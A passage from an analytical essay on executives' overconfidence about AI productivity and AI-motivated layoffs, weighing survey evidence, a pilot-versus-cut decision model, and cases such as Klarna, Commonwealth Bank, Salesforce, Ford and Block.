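The 502,000 comes from another question, about how the firm's use of AI would affect its total employment over the next 12 months. Executives chose from ranges such as a decrease of 1% to 5%. Baslandze and colleagues converted the ranges to midpoints and weighted the firms to represent the US economy, which gave a decline of 0.37%. The figure is a net change, so it includes jobs that companies leave unfilled and subtracts jobs that smaller firms expect to add. It is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 78,000 to 925,000. Fortune compared it with announced layoffs,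 which makes the increase look much larger than the survey can show.

Finance firms expected the steepest decline, 1.2%, while large firms overall expected 0.7%. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports "little evidence" that firms had experienced or anticipated near-term employment declines because of AI.

The survey's questions about productivity provide better evidence of overconfidence. Finance chiefs said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effects on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0%, while their other estimates implied 1.8%.

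Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026. This would fit a one-year lag, but the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives. If they overestimate what AI does for their staff, they may overestimate next year's revenue as well. Actual revenue for 2026 should help settle the question.

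### Who overestimates the time saved

If overconfidence comes from being far from the work, employees should have more modest views of AI than executives do. Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions in December 2025.

| Expected effect of AI over the next three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
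| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Employees expected smaller productivity gains from AI than executives did, but credited it with larger gains over the past three years. Employees have a reason to hope that AI will create jobs, so their forecasts are not a neutral standard.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half saw almost no change, while a small group saved more than 20% of their working time. An executive who hears mostly from that group will overestimate how much time the whole staff could save.

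Seniority may also affect how much people expect from AI. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 162 practitioners how long a one-day task would take with AI. Senior practitioners were the most likely to say it would take a quarter of the time. Nobody timed them, so they may use the tools better or may just be more optimistic.

Studies that timed people using AI found that they often misjudged their own work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. They estimated their speed without AI fairly well but expected to be twice as fast with it as they were. On the easiest versions of the tasks, AI made them ten seconds slower because using the chat window took time. People who had used AI in an earlier round believed more strongly that it sped them up, so practice did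 not correct the error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that AI slowed experienced developers down. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24%, and even after finishing, they thought it had saved them 20%.

Executives can't correct their own overconfidence just by asking employees whether AI saves time, because employees may sincerely report savings that don't exist. Measuring how much work gets done and how long it takes is more reliable than either group's impression.

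### Why confidence may now be justified

Much of this evidence is already old. The two executive surveys closed in January 2026, and one asked about a period that began around the release of ChatGPT. The developers who were slower with AI used tools from early 2025. AI has improved greatly since then, and agents now finish long software tasks that those tools could not. Executives who believed in 2024 that AI could do most of a junior programmer's coding had little evidence for it, but those who believe it now may be right.

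Executives were also changing their minds as the technology improved. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of UK firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and the fall in employment that UK executives expected over three years grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. If they were responding to what they saw AI do, many were learning rather than being overconfident. Some may have been underconfident. Among US firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% told Baslandze and colleagues that the technology was too immature, a judgment that may have been outdated within months.

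An executive can have good reason to expect that AI will soon be able to do a job, even without proof that it can do the job today, because several years of rapid improvement are evidence that the technology will keep improving. The trend is weaker evidence of exactly when AI will be able to do the job, which matters because a job cut takes effect on a specific date.

AI companies report that AI now writes much of their code. This is better evidence than a vendor's demonstration, because these companies depend on the code working. But they also have unusually skilled staff, early access to the best models and an interest in showing what their products can do. An insurer can't assume it would get the same results with a claims system from the 1990s.

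Errors in estimating time saved may also matter less as AI improves. Expecting to save 24% and losing time instead is a serious mistake, but someone who expects to save 70% and saves 50% is still right to use AI, even though they are also overconfident. The size of the error still matters for job cuts, because a company that plans for 70% will dismiss too many people.

### Why doing the tasks is not the same as doing the job

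A company that cuts 30% of its staff needs its remaining employees to produce an average of 43% more to get the same work done. A cut as deep as Block's requires about 67% more, unless some of the former staff weren't needed. Block's reported 40% increase in output per engineer falls short of that.

Suppose an insurer employs ten claims handlers who each work 40 hours a week. AI can do tasks that take up 24 of each handler's hours, such as reading documents and drafting letters, but someone still has to spend six hours per handler checking the results. The other 16 hours go to work such as negotiating with repair shops and calming angry customers. Each handler's old workload now takes 22 hours, so the work of all ten requires 5.5 people.

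That would justify a deep cut. But an executive who hears that AI can do 60% of the work might dismiss six of the ten handlers, leaving four people with 160 hours a week to do 220 hours of work. Even if AI became so reliable that nobody had to check it, the company would still need four handlers for the tasks AI can't do. The company could combine the remaining work into fewer jobs only if the handlers can take over one another's cases. If each knows a different kind of insurance, or if most customers call on Monday morning, the company may need more than four.

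Jobs also consist of tasks that depend on one another. If AI gets each step of a 20-step process right 95% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, it completes the whole process correctly only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A demonstration of one step can therefore look nearly perfect even though the whole process fails more often than it succeeds. For the same reason, a small improvement in the model can suddenly make a job much easier to automate, which is one reason executives find it hard to judge when AI is ready.

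Finance chiefs seem to recognize the difference between tasks and jobs. Baslandze and colleagues counted how often firms described AI as replacing work in an occupation and how often as enhancing it. Among the occupations that firms mentioned often enough to compare, only office and administrative support had more mentions of replacement than of enhancement, about twice as many. Computer and information technology jobs had six mentions of replacement for every ten of enhancement, and management jobs had fewer than two.

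## Cutting before proof and the value of waiting

If an executive isn't sure how much of a job AI can do, the company can run the AI alongside its staff for some months before deciding whether to cut. The value of waiting depends on the fifth premise, that mistaken cuts are costly to undo.

### How many companies cut before proof

The most widely quoted evidence that companies don't wait for proof before cutting jobs comes from Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. In December 2025 they surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries about cuts and hiring slowdowns, separating those made in anticipation of AI from those that followed its use. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in the newsletter Work Forward, breaks down the results.

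| What the company had done | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large cuts because of actual AI implementation | 2% |

The two researchers later wrote that anticipatory cuts, "actual or planned," were thirty times as numerous as cuts from actual implementation, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. That ratio divides 60% by 2%, so it compares anticipatory cuts of any size with only the large realized ones. Large anticipatory cuts were about ten times as common as large realized cuts. The breakdown has no share for smaller realized cuts, but its four answers add up to 91%. If each executive could give only one answer, smaller realized cuts made up at most 9% and all realized cuts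 at most 11%, so anticipatory cuts were at least five times as common as realized ones.

Other surveys found far fewer AI-related cuts of any kind. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. According to Charter's report on the same research, 5% said AI had reduced headcount and 4% said it had increased it. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reported that AI had reduced headcount at 31% of companies.

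Some of the difference may come from who answered the surveys. For their US and UK panels, Yotzov and colleagues recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. They cite earlier research suggesting that up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can be impostors. Nothing suggests that this happened in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, but the press release for their full report, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), does not explain how they recruited respondents. The two founded the institute, an advisory firm that benefits if companies decide they need help measuring what AI is worth.

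The true share of companies that have cut jobs in anticipation of AI's gains is therefore probably well below 60%. The claim that such cuts outnumber those based on what AI has already done is more plausible. John Graham, a Duke University economist who worked on Baslandze and colleagues' survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune that the productivity executives see today is more a wish than a realized fact.

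Realized cuts could also be rare because companies whose AI works choose to keep their staff. EY (2025) surveyed 500 US decision-makers and found that companies were most often reinvesting their productivity gains in areas such as research, cybersecurity and retraining. So the 2% figure doesn't mean that AI works at only 2% of companies. Anticipatory cuts can also be based on evidence. A company that tested AI in one office and then cut staff everywhere before installing it more widely would still have cut in anticipation.

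### Why a cut is hard to reverse

Severance is the easiest cost to measure. Block's restructuring charge of $450 million to $500 million is mostly for notice periods, severance and benefits, according to a regulatory filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Spread over 4,000 jobs, that is about $112,000 to $125,000 each. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, the company needs about seven months of savings to recover the charge, and it doesn't get the money back if it rehires the person.

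Rehiring may also cost more than keeping the employee. Suppose a company pays $60,000 in severance to an employee who earns $100,000, then fills the job again six months later at $115,000. It has saved $50,000 in wages, so it is $10,000 behind, and it will pay $15,000 more every year from then on. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice on the subject, predicts that companies will rehire up to 30% of the employees displaced by AI by 2029, often at higher cost.

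Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports a survey of 600 human resources professionals whose companies had made layoffs in the past year. For 30.9%, bringing roles back cost more than the cuts had saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. In its heading for these results, Careerminds claims that 75% of organizations found the cuts cost more than they saved, which is wrong unless breaking even counts as a loss. The company sells career services for dismissed employees and workforce planning tools, so it stands to gain both when companies lay people off and when they regret it.

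Tacit knowledge, the know-how that employees use but nobody has written down, is harder to price. For example, a claims handler may know which repair shop inflates its bills. In the Careerminds survey, 32.9% of respondents said their company had lost critical skills and expertise, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap.

A company can also lose people it meant to keep. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Syndio's chief executive, Colacurcio (2026), describes how the software company eliminated roles in May and gave some of the remaining employees more responsibility and a sales quota. Several of them resigned within months. In August, Syndio rehired a labor economist it had dismissed after five years there, which restored his knowledge but not that of the employees who had resigned.

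Customers who leave because of poor service may not return when the service improves. If 10,000 customers leave who would each have brought in $100 of profit a year for five more years, the company loses $5 million. Only $1 million of that appears in the first year's accounts, so the company may decide that a cut has paid off when it hasn't.

The harm from hiring fewer juniors takes the longest to appear. In the Careerminds survey, 31.5% of respondents said entry-level roles were the most affected. Suppose a company hires 20 juniors a year and half of them become senior specialists five years later. If it hires none for two years, it will eventually be 20 specialists short, and hiring more juniors then won't help for another five years. It could recruit specialists from competitors, but they may have stopped hiring juniors too. If AI can do the specialists' work by then, the shortage won't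 matter.

Whether AI has already reduced junior hiring is disputed. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. According to Work Forward, two Google economists objected that half of the decline had appeared by June 2023, too soon for companies to have replaced juniors with AI. This is a good objection to the claim that AI had already taken over junior work, but a weaker one to the claim that companies froze hiring because they expected it to, which they could do without a working system.

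Hiring freezes are easier to reverse than layoffs, and moving people to other work keeps their knowledge in the company. But 55.1% of the people Careerminds surveyed said their companies had not formally considered retraining or redeployment.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose cutting jobs now would save a company $20 million over the next year if AI performs and lose it $30 million if it doesn't, including the cost of reversing the cuts. The company could instead run a six-month pilot that will reveal whether AI performs. If it does, the company makes the cuts after the pilot and saves $10 million in the remaining half year. If it doesn't, the company keeps its staff and loses nothing.

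If *p* is the chance that AI performs, the expected gains in millions of dollars are

$$\text{Cut at once} = 20p - 30(1-p) = 50p - 30$$

$$\text{Pilot first} = 10p + 0(1-p) = 10p$$

| Chance that AI performs | Cut at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$5m | $5m |
| 60% | $0 | $6m |
| 70% | $5m | $7m |
| 75% | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| 80% | $10m | $8m |
| 90% | $15m | $9m |

Cutting at once has a positive expected value when the probability of success is above 60%, but it beats the pilot only above 75%. Between those thresholds, an executive can present a sound business case for the cut and still be making a mistake, because the case compares cutting with doing nothing. At 70%, cutting at once is worth $5 million, and waiting is worth $2 million more. Economists call this extra gain from learning more before a decision that is costly to reverse the value of waiting.

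Now suppose the executive believes the chance is 80% when it is really 60%. Cutting at once seems to be worth $10 million and the pilot $8 million, so the executive cuts. The true expected gain from cutting at once is zero, while the pilot's is $6 million.

Overconfidence does no harm here if it doesn't change the decision. An executive who puts the odds at 70% when they are really 60% still runs the pilot. Underconfidence can cost just as much as overconfidence. An executive who puts the odds at 70% when they are really 90% also runs the pilot, and gives up $6 million by not cutting jobs at once.

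### What the example leaves out

The example covers one year, but a successful cut may save money for much longer. Over three years, the savings would be $60 million with an immediate cut and $50 million after a pilot. If the loss is still $30 million, cutting at once has a positive expected value above a chance of just 33%. It still beats the pilot only above 75%, because waiting costs the same $10 million if AI performs and avoids the same $30 million loss if it doesn't. With *D* as the savings that waiting forfeits and *L* as the loss it avoids, cutting at once is better when

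$$p > \frac{L}{L+D}$$

Long-lasting savings therefore make a stronger case for cutting than for cutting now.

Pilot results can also be wrong. If they are right only 80% of the time, and a mistaken cut after the pilot still costs the full $30 million, the pilot is worth $2.4 million instead of $6 million when the AI has a 60% chance of working. The threshold for cutting at once falls from 75% to 67%. The example also counts only the time a pilot takes, not the money needed to run it.

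A pilot is useful only if someone measures the results. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* reported that, in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, only 4% of companies with unmeasured pilots said they got a great deal of value from AI. The figure was 18% for companies that had put AI into full use without assessing it, and 44% for those that measured results afterwards. Measurement probably didn't cause all of that difference, since companies whose AI works well have more reason to measure it. But executives who have run only an unmeasured pilot have waited the six months without learning much.

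The example also treats AI as either performing or failing, when it may do half of the work well. And it assumes the company can afford to lose $30 million and cares only about the average result.

### The case for moving first

Jack Dorsey argued for cutting early when he announced Block's layoffs. "I think most companies are late," he wrote to shareholders, as Fortune (2026) reported. In his memo to employees, which Gruber (2026) quotes, he said he could cut gradually over months or years, or do it immediately. He chose to cut immediately because "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale."

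There are three arguments for moving first, and each can be added to the example:

- **Rivals gain while a company waits.** Suppose that, if AI performs, rivals that have already cut take $5 million of the company's profit during the pilot.
- **Waiting prolongs anxiety.** Suppose employees who fear for their jobs work less well or leave, at a cost of $3 million whatever the pilot shows.
- **AI may become productive only after the company reorganizes around it.** Suppose the pilot, which leaves the old organization in place, misses half of the cases in which AI would have performed after a full reorganization.

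| Version of the example | Cutting at once beats the pilot above | Pilot's advantage at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | $6m |
| Rivals gain | 67% | $3m |
| Anxiety | 68% | $3m |
| Pilot misses half the successes | 67% | $3m |
| All three | 54% | −$3m |

Together, the three arguments justify an immediate cut at 60%, though no single one does. An executive who believed the figure was 80% when it was really 60% would then have made the better choice by accident. The amounts are invented, so this conclusion applies to a particular company only if it has reason to think its own are this large.

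If the rivals' AI fails and the company gains $5 million from customers who leave them, the threshold in the rivals version rises from 67% to 70%.

Dorsey's argument about morale is stronger against repeated layoffs than against running a pilot first, because a pilot followed by one cut is still one round of layoffs. Fortune (2026) agreed that serial layoffs hurt morale but added that "big cuts can also be dumb cuts," citing the people Elon Musk fired from X and then rehired. It also noted that Block had already been through several rounds of layoffs. Syndio found that a single restructuring can also unsettle the people who stay.

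Cutting half the jobs now and deciding on the rest in six months can be the best choice if the remaining staff are able to cover for AI that fails in a few posts. Without that cover, suppose the half cut brings half the gain or half the loss of the full cut, and shows whether AI performs. Its expected value is then exactly halfway between those of cutting at once and running the pilot, so it is never the best choice. But if cover from the remaining staff keeps the cost of failure to $5 million, the half cut is worth $7 million at a 60% chance that AI performs, more than the pilot, and it is the best choice whenever that chance is between 50% and 83%.

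Baslandze and colleagues cite research on the 1990s computing boom suggesting that productivity gains came in sectors where firms reorganized production to take advantage of the technology. KPMG's Tim Walsh told Axios that most companies can't yet see a return on their AI, partly because it takes time to change processes they have used for years. A pilot that only gives employees a chatbot may therefore fail even though AI could do much of the work in a redesigned department.

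However, reorganizing doesn't have to begin with layoffs. A company could completely redesign one department while keeping its staff, then see what work is left for them. In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque, Davenport and Scade recommend breaking jobs into tasks and redesigning the process before setting a headcount target. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most closely associated with investing in AI to improve products or reach customers, rather than only to cut costs.

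Layoffs may make AI less productive. In Fortune (2026), Mark Ma, who researches AI-related layoffs, argued that job cuts damage employees' attitudes toward AI, which are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm that uses it becomes more productive. Ma and colleagues drew on millions of employee reviews. If layoffs lowered the chance of success from 80% to 70%, cutting at once would be worth $5 million instead of $10 million. Layoffs after a successful pilot could do similar damage, so this is as much an argument against layoffs in general as it is for waiting.

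### Whether rapid improvement favors waiting

Dorsey also told shareholders that AI tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week," Capital Brief reported. Whether such rapid improvement is a reason to cut jobs now depends on what happens to a company that cuts slightly too early.

Suppose AI that fails today is certain to perform in six months. If the $30 million loss builds up evenly over the year, a company that cuts too early loses $15 million in the first half and saves $10 million in the second, for a net loss of $5 million. A company that waits saves $10 million. Cutting too early is therefore worse than waiting by $15 million instead of $30 million, which lowers the threshold for cutting at once from 75% to 60%.

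If the whole loss comes in the first six months, because customers leave or the company has to rebuild a department, better AI arrives too late to prevent it. The threshold then stays at 75% no matter how quickly AI improves. Rapid improvement favors an early cut only if the damage stops once AI can do the work.

The case for waiting is strongest where AI probably can't do the job yet. If there is a 20% chance that AI is ready today but it is certain to be ready in six months, waiting is worth $10 million. Cutting at once is worth nothing on average, even if the losses build up evenly and stop when AI improves.

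Pilot results also go out of date as AI rapidly improves. A company that tested AI in March and rejected it may be wrong by September, and if it doesn't test again, its caution is no better founded than another company's enthusiasm. Shorter pilots help. An insurer, for example, could run a new model on last year's claims and compare the model's decisions with its staff's, although this wouldn't show how the model deals with angry customers. If a pilot took three months instead of six, waiting would forfeit only $5 million, and cutting jobs immediately would be better only if the chance of success were above 86%.

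## What happened to companies that cut

Companies that cut jobs without a pilot find out afterwards whether AI can do the work, and some results are now available. Surveys cover the most companies, but they rely on managers' own judgment of how the cuts went. More is known about a few companies, such as Klarna and Block, though they attract attention partly because their cases are unusual.

### What managers say about their cuts

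Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies all had at least $1 billion in revenue and were piloting or using AI agents or similar automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with high returns on the technology were about as likely to have cut jobs as those with modest or negative returns.

Gartner's survey doesn't show that the cuts lost money. It compared how often companies had cut, so a company that closed 1% of its posts could count the same as one that closed 40%. In Angelo (2026), *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts." Small cuts would have little effect on returns either way, so the survey is weak evidence about cuts as deep as Block's.

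Gartner's finding is better evidence of how companies decide to cut jobs. If they cut only after AI had produced good results, cuts should be much more common where returns are high. Gartner found almost no difference between companies with high and low returns, which suggests that many cut without looking at results. However, the executives reported their returns after the cuts, and some may have based their decision on a pilot that went better than the full rollout.

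The 80% probably also includes cuts unrelated to AI. In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount because of AI, TechSpot reported. Gartner, which sells advice on the subject, recommends investing in employees' skills and roles instead of laying people off.

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, sponsored two other surveys that are often quoted. Its *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports a research firm's survey of 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organizations, conducted in February and March 2025. Of these leaders, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies.

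TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* cites Forrester as finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Orgvue's figure is also 55%, so this may be the same result repeated rather than one from a second study.

The later survey covered 300 US human resources managers in September 2025. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reported that 32% of organizations that had cut jobs on the promise of savings from AI had to rehire staff. The report does not include the number of surveyed managers who worked at such organizations. If 100 did, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

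In the same survey, 23% of companies that made layoffs had relied on general assumptions about AI instead of analyzing specific roles. Orgvue, whose software is designed for role-by-role analysis, presents this as a warning. But if most of the others analyzed the roles, the typical company had at least some evidence before it cut jobs, though an analysis on paper is much weaker evidence than a trial.

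The human resources managers Careerminds surveyed were more positive. They said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems at 21.4% of their companies and had successfully replaced some of the roles at 66.1%. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

### Why regret is not proof of a loss

An executive who admits to wrong decisions about layoffs may mean only that the company let some of the wrong people go. Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs that pay $100,000 each and spends $60,000 per person on severance. AI takes over 85 of the jobs, and after six months the company refills the other 15 at $115,000 each. In the first year, the company saves $9.1 million in wages, or $3.1 million after severance. It saves about $8.3 million in each later year.

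The company's executives could truthfully tell one survey that they had made wrong decisions and another that they had to rehire. The cut would still have paid off unless the mistakes made in those six months cost more than the savings. Careerminds' results fit this pattern. Just over 8% of respondents would take the same approach again, though 87.5% said AI had replaced at least some of the roles.

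Companies can also lose money from job cuts without regretting them, because managers may blame a competitor if customers leave slowly over two years. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a British company that develops employment tests, suggested that companies whose shareholders had liked the cuts might prefer to undo them quietly, so reversals may go unnoticed (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*).

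### How many people companies take back

In a survey of 2,036 workers sponsored by SHL, 19% of the Americans said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. If that were true of all US workers, it would be about 30 million people, more than 200 times the number of AI-attributed job cuts Challenger counted this year. Some respondents may have meant that AI took over part of their work, or the sample may have been unusual. SHL also sells hiring tests, so it benefits when employers hire.

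Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reported on an analysis of employment records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies by Visier, which sells workforce software. About 5.3% of laid-off employees were later rehired by the same employer. This figure covers layoffs for any reason, so the rate after AI-driven cuts could be higher or lower.

Visier's 5.3% is compatible with Orgvue's 32% because Visier counted people and Orgvue counted organizations. A company that dismisses 100 people and brings back one counts as one that rehired. Companies may also fill a post with somebody new, and Visier's figure doesn't include those hires.

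A company may rehire even though its AI works. The staffing firm Robert Half asked employers why they had reversed AI-related cuts and let them give several reasons. According to HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 38% said that AI needed more human oversight than expected, and 38% said that demand had grown. For example, a company that automates half its support work and then doubles its number of customers needs as many support staff as before.

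The cost of a reversal depends on whether the company needs the same person back. Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return, and that those who would consider it ask for more money. But TNW cited Forrester's view that the jobs tend to come back offshore or at significantly lower pay. In that case the employer may lose little, and the former employees bear most of the cost.

### Layoffs, employee reviews and productivity

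Mark Ma and his colleagues used company data instead of asking managers how their cuts had gone. They analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, thousands of financial reports, and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. They found that the average share return around AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative afterward. Firms whose employees viewed AI more favorably were also more productive.

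Ma concludes that cutting jobs in the name of AI is self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the technology and companies don't get the gains they expected. The research was probably published in *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market* (2026), by Yuye Ding, Mark Shuai Ma, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang.

The claim that layoffs turn employees against AI is fairly convincing, since the change followed the announcements and job security was the most negative topic in the reviews. But the mix of people writing reviews may also change. Suppose 20% of comments about AI are negative before a layoff, and that afterwards dismissed employees write a third of the comments, 80% of them negative. The overall negative share would rise to 40% even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

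Ma said in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that negative sentiment about AI was hurting productivity. That claim rests on an association, and the cause could run the other way, since employees may like AI better at companies where it works well. A well-run company may also train its people properly and be more productive for many other reasons.

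A stronger test would compare companies that blamed AI for layoffs with similar companies that laid off the same share of staff for other reasons, then track productivity in both groups. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether blaming AI does any harm beyond that of the layoffs.

Ma and his colleagues also studied what managers said about AI in roughly 10,000 earnings calls. The managers' tone was consistently optimistic and had no significant relationship with productivity, which suggests that an executive's enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether AI is working at the company. But if nearly all executives sound optimistic, their tone varies too little to predict much.

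Another analysis of employee reviews suggests that employees react to empty promises about AI as well as to layoffs. *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (Axios, 2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders claimed more than they had put in place. That compares with 12.6% at companies where both messaging and implementation were strong, and 7.2% at companies where implementation was stronger than messaging. A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI can easily fall into the first group, because employees can see that the system meant to replace their colleagues isn't ready.

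### Companies that adopted AI and hired less

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against a gloomy reading. Rice and Guerrini, both central-bank economists, matched 1,296 listed companies that repeatedly said on earnings calls that they used AI with similar companies in the same sector that didn't.

Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, adopters' revenue grew more slowly than that of the matched companies, while employment growth was about the same. After the release, adopters' employment growth was about 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The gap in revenue growth closed, and revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

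A company with 10,000 employees would therefore end the year with about 70 fewer than it otherwise would have, without any clear loss of revenue. About half of the gain in revenue per employee comes from employing fewer people. The study covers companies that adopted AI, many of which made no layoffs. It suggests that companies can use AI to grow with slightly fewer people, but not that they can cut a fifth of their staff at once.

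### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made one of the first large claims for AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

Most of those agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna saved money largely by buying less of their time. Its own workforce also shrank, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left.

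In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Bussewitz reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Klarna wanted customers to be able to reach a person and started with a small pilot.

Klarna kept using the assistant, though. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal, and had saved the company $60 million. Those are Klarna's own figures, and they don't account for customers who left because of bad service.

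Klarna's AI was already answering customers when the company reduced its use of human agents, so the cut was based at least partly on work the AI was already doing. Klarna seems to have wrongly assumed that a system that could handle the first two thirds of chats could soon handle most of the rest. The remaining chats were probably harder, since the assistant would take the simple questions first.

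### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per person per working day. If an agent takes 20 calls a day, the bot had freed up 20 people. The 45 may have done other work as well, but the bot would have needed to take over that work too to replace them.

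The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cut. It apologized and let the employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. In a statement quoted in HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*, the bank conceded that its "initial assessment" of the 45 roles had been a mistake.

This is one of the clearest examples of an AI-driven cut that the employer's evidence didn't support. The mistake cost little to correct because the bank is very large and reversed the decision within weeks. The bank already had the information it needed in its call volumes and overtime records, but acted only after the union objected. Where employees have no union or tribunal, a similar mistake might never become public.

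### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce sells business software, including AI customer service agents that it also uses. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads." *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a CNBC report whose headline described this as 4,000 layoffs.

That headline overstates what is known. Salesforce told CNBC that it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It had also moved hundreds of employees into areas such as sales. It did not say how many of the 4,000 it had dismissed.

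According to Benioff, the AI agents and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. Support staff had fallen by 44%, so the cut roughly matched the AI's share of the conversations. If the figures are right, this is a realized cut. But as at Klarna, the conversations left for people are probably harder and longer, so their half of the conversations could easily be more than half the work.

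Salesforce also has a commercial reason to report success, because customers are more likely to buy an AI agent that its maker relies on. Still, in an October 2026 article on companies that went back to human staff, Bussewitz names Klarna and Ford but not Salesforce. The omission is weak evidence that Salesforce's cut has lasted, since companies don't always announce a reversal.

### Ford's 350 engineers

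Bussewitz reports that in June 2026 Ford said it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. The case is often described as Ford replacing engineers with AI and then having to bring them back, but that claim goes further than Bussewitz's report.

That account doesn't show that Ford had cut engineers because of AI. Ford promoted some of the 350 from within the company. It has cut salaried jobs in recent years, but it attributed the large rounds to high costs and the shift to electric vehicles. Ford's case is a reversal in the sense used here only if the company also cut quality engineers because it expected AI to do their work.

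Ford kept using AI. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had been "an important part of our quality gains" and worked well with the engineers' expertise. The tools fell short of what Ford expected, which is evidence that executives can overestimate AI. The episode also shows how a company can correct this error by adding experienced people to a system that is useful but can't work alone.

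### Block's results since February

Block's job cut was much deeper than any of these, and its business has done well since. The company rehired a few of the people it dismissed, but nowhere near enough to reverse the cut.

*Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported that Block's adjusted operating income rose to $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $480 million a year earlier. Gross profit rose 22%. Block now expects gross profit of $12.63 billion for the year, about $0.4 billion more than it forecast when it announced the layoffs.

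Block kept growing after the layoffs, but it's less clear that they helped, because gross profit was already up 24% year over year in the last quarter before them. In Adams (2026), *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster with AI despite the smaller staff. That may be true, but growth hasn't sped up so far.

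Much of the growth came from lending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reported that consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion, and attributed the increase in adjusted operating income "almost entirely" to the lending business of Cash App, Block's consumer finance app. That explanation leaves out the savings from the job cut. The table breaks down the change, and its last cost row is calculated from the other rows.

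| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2,660m | $3,240m | +$580m |
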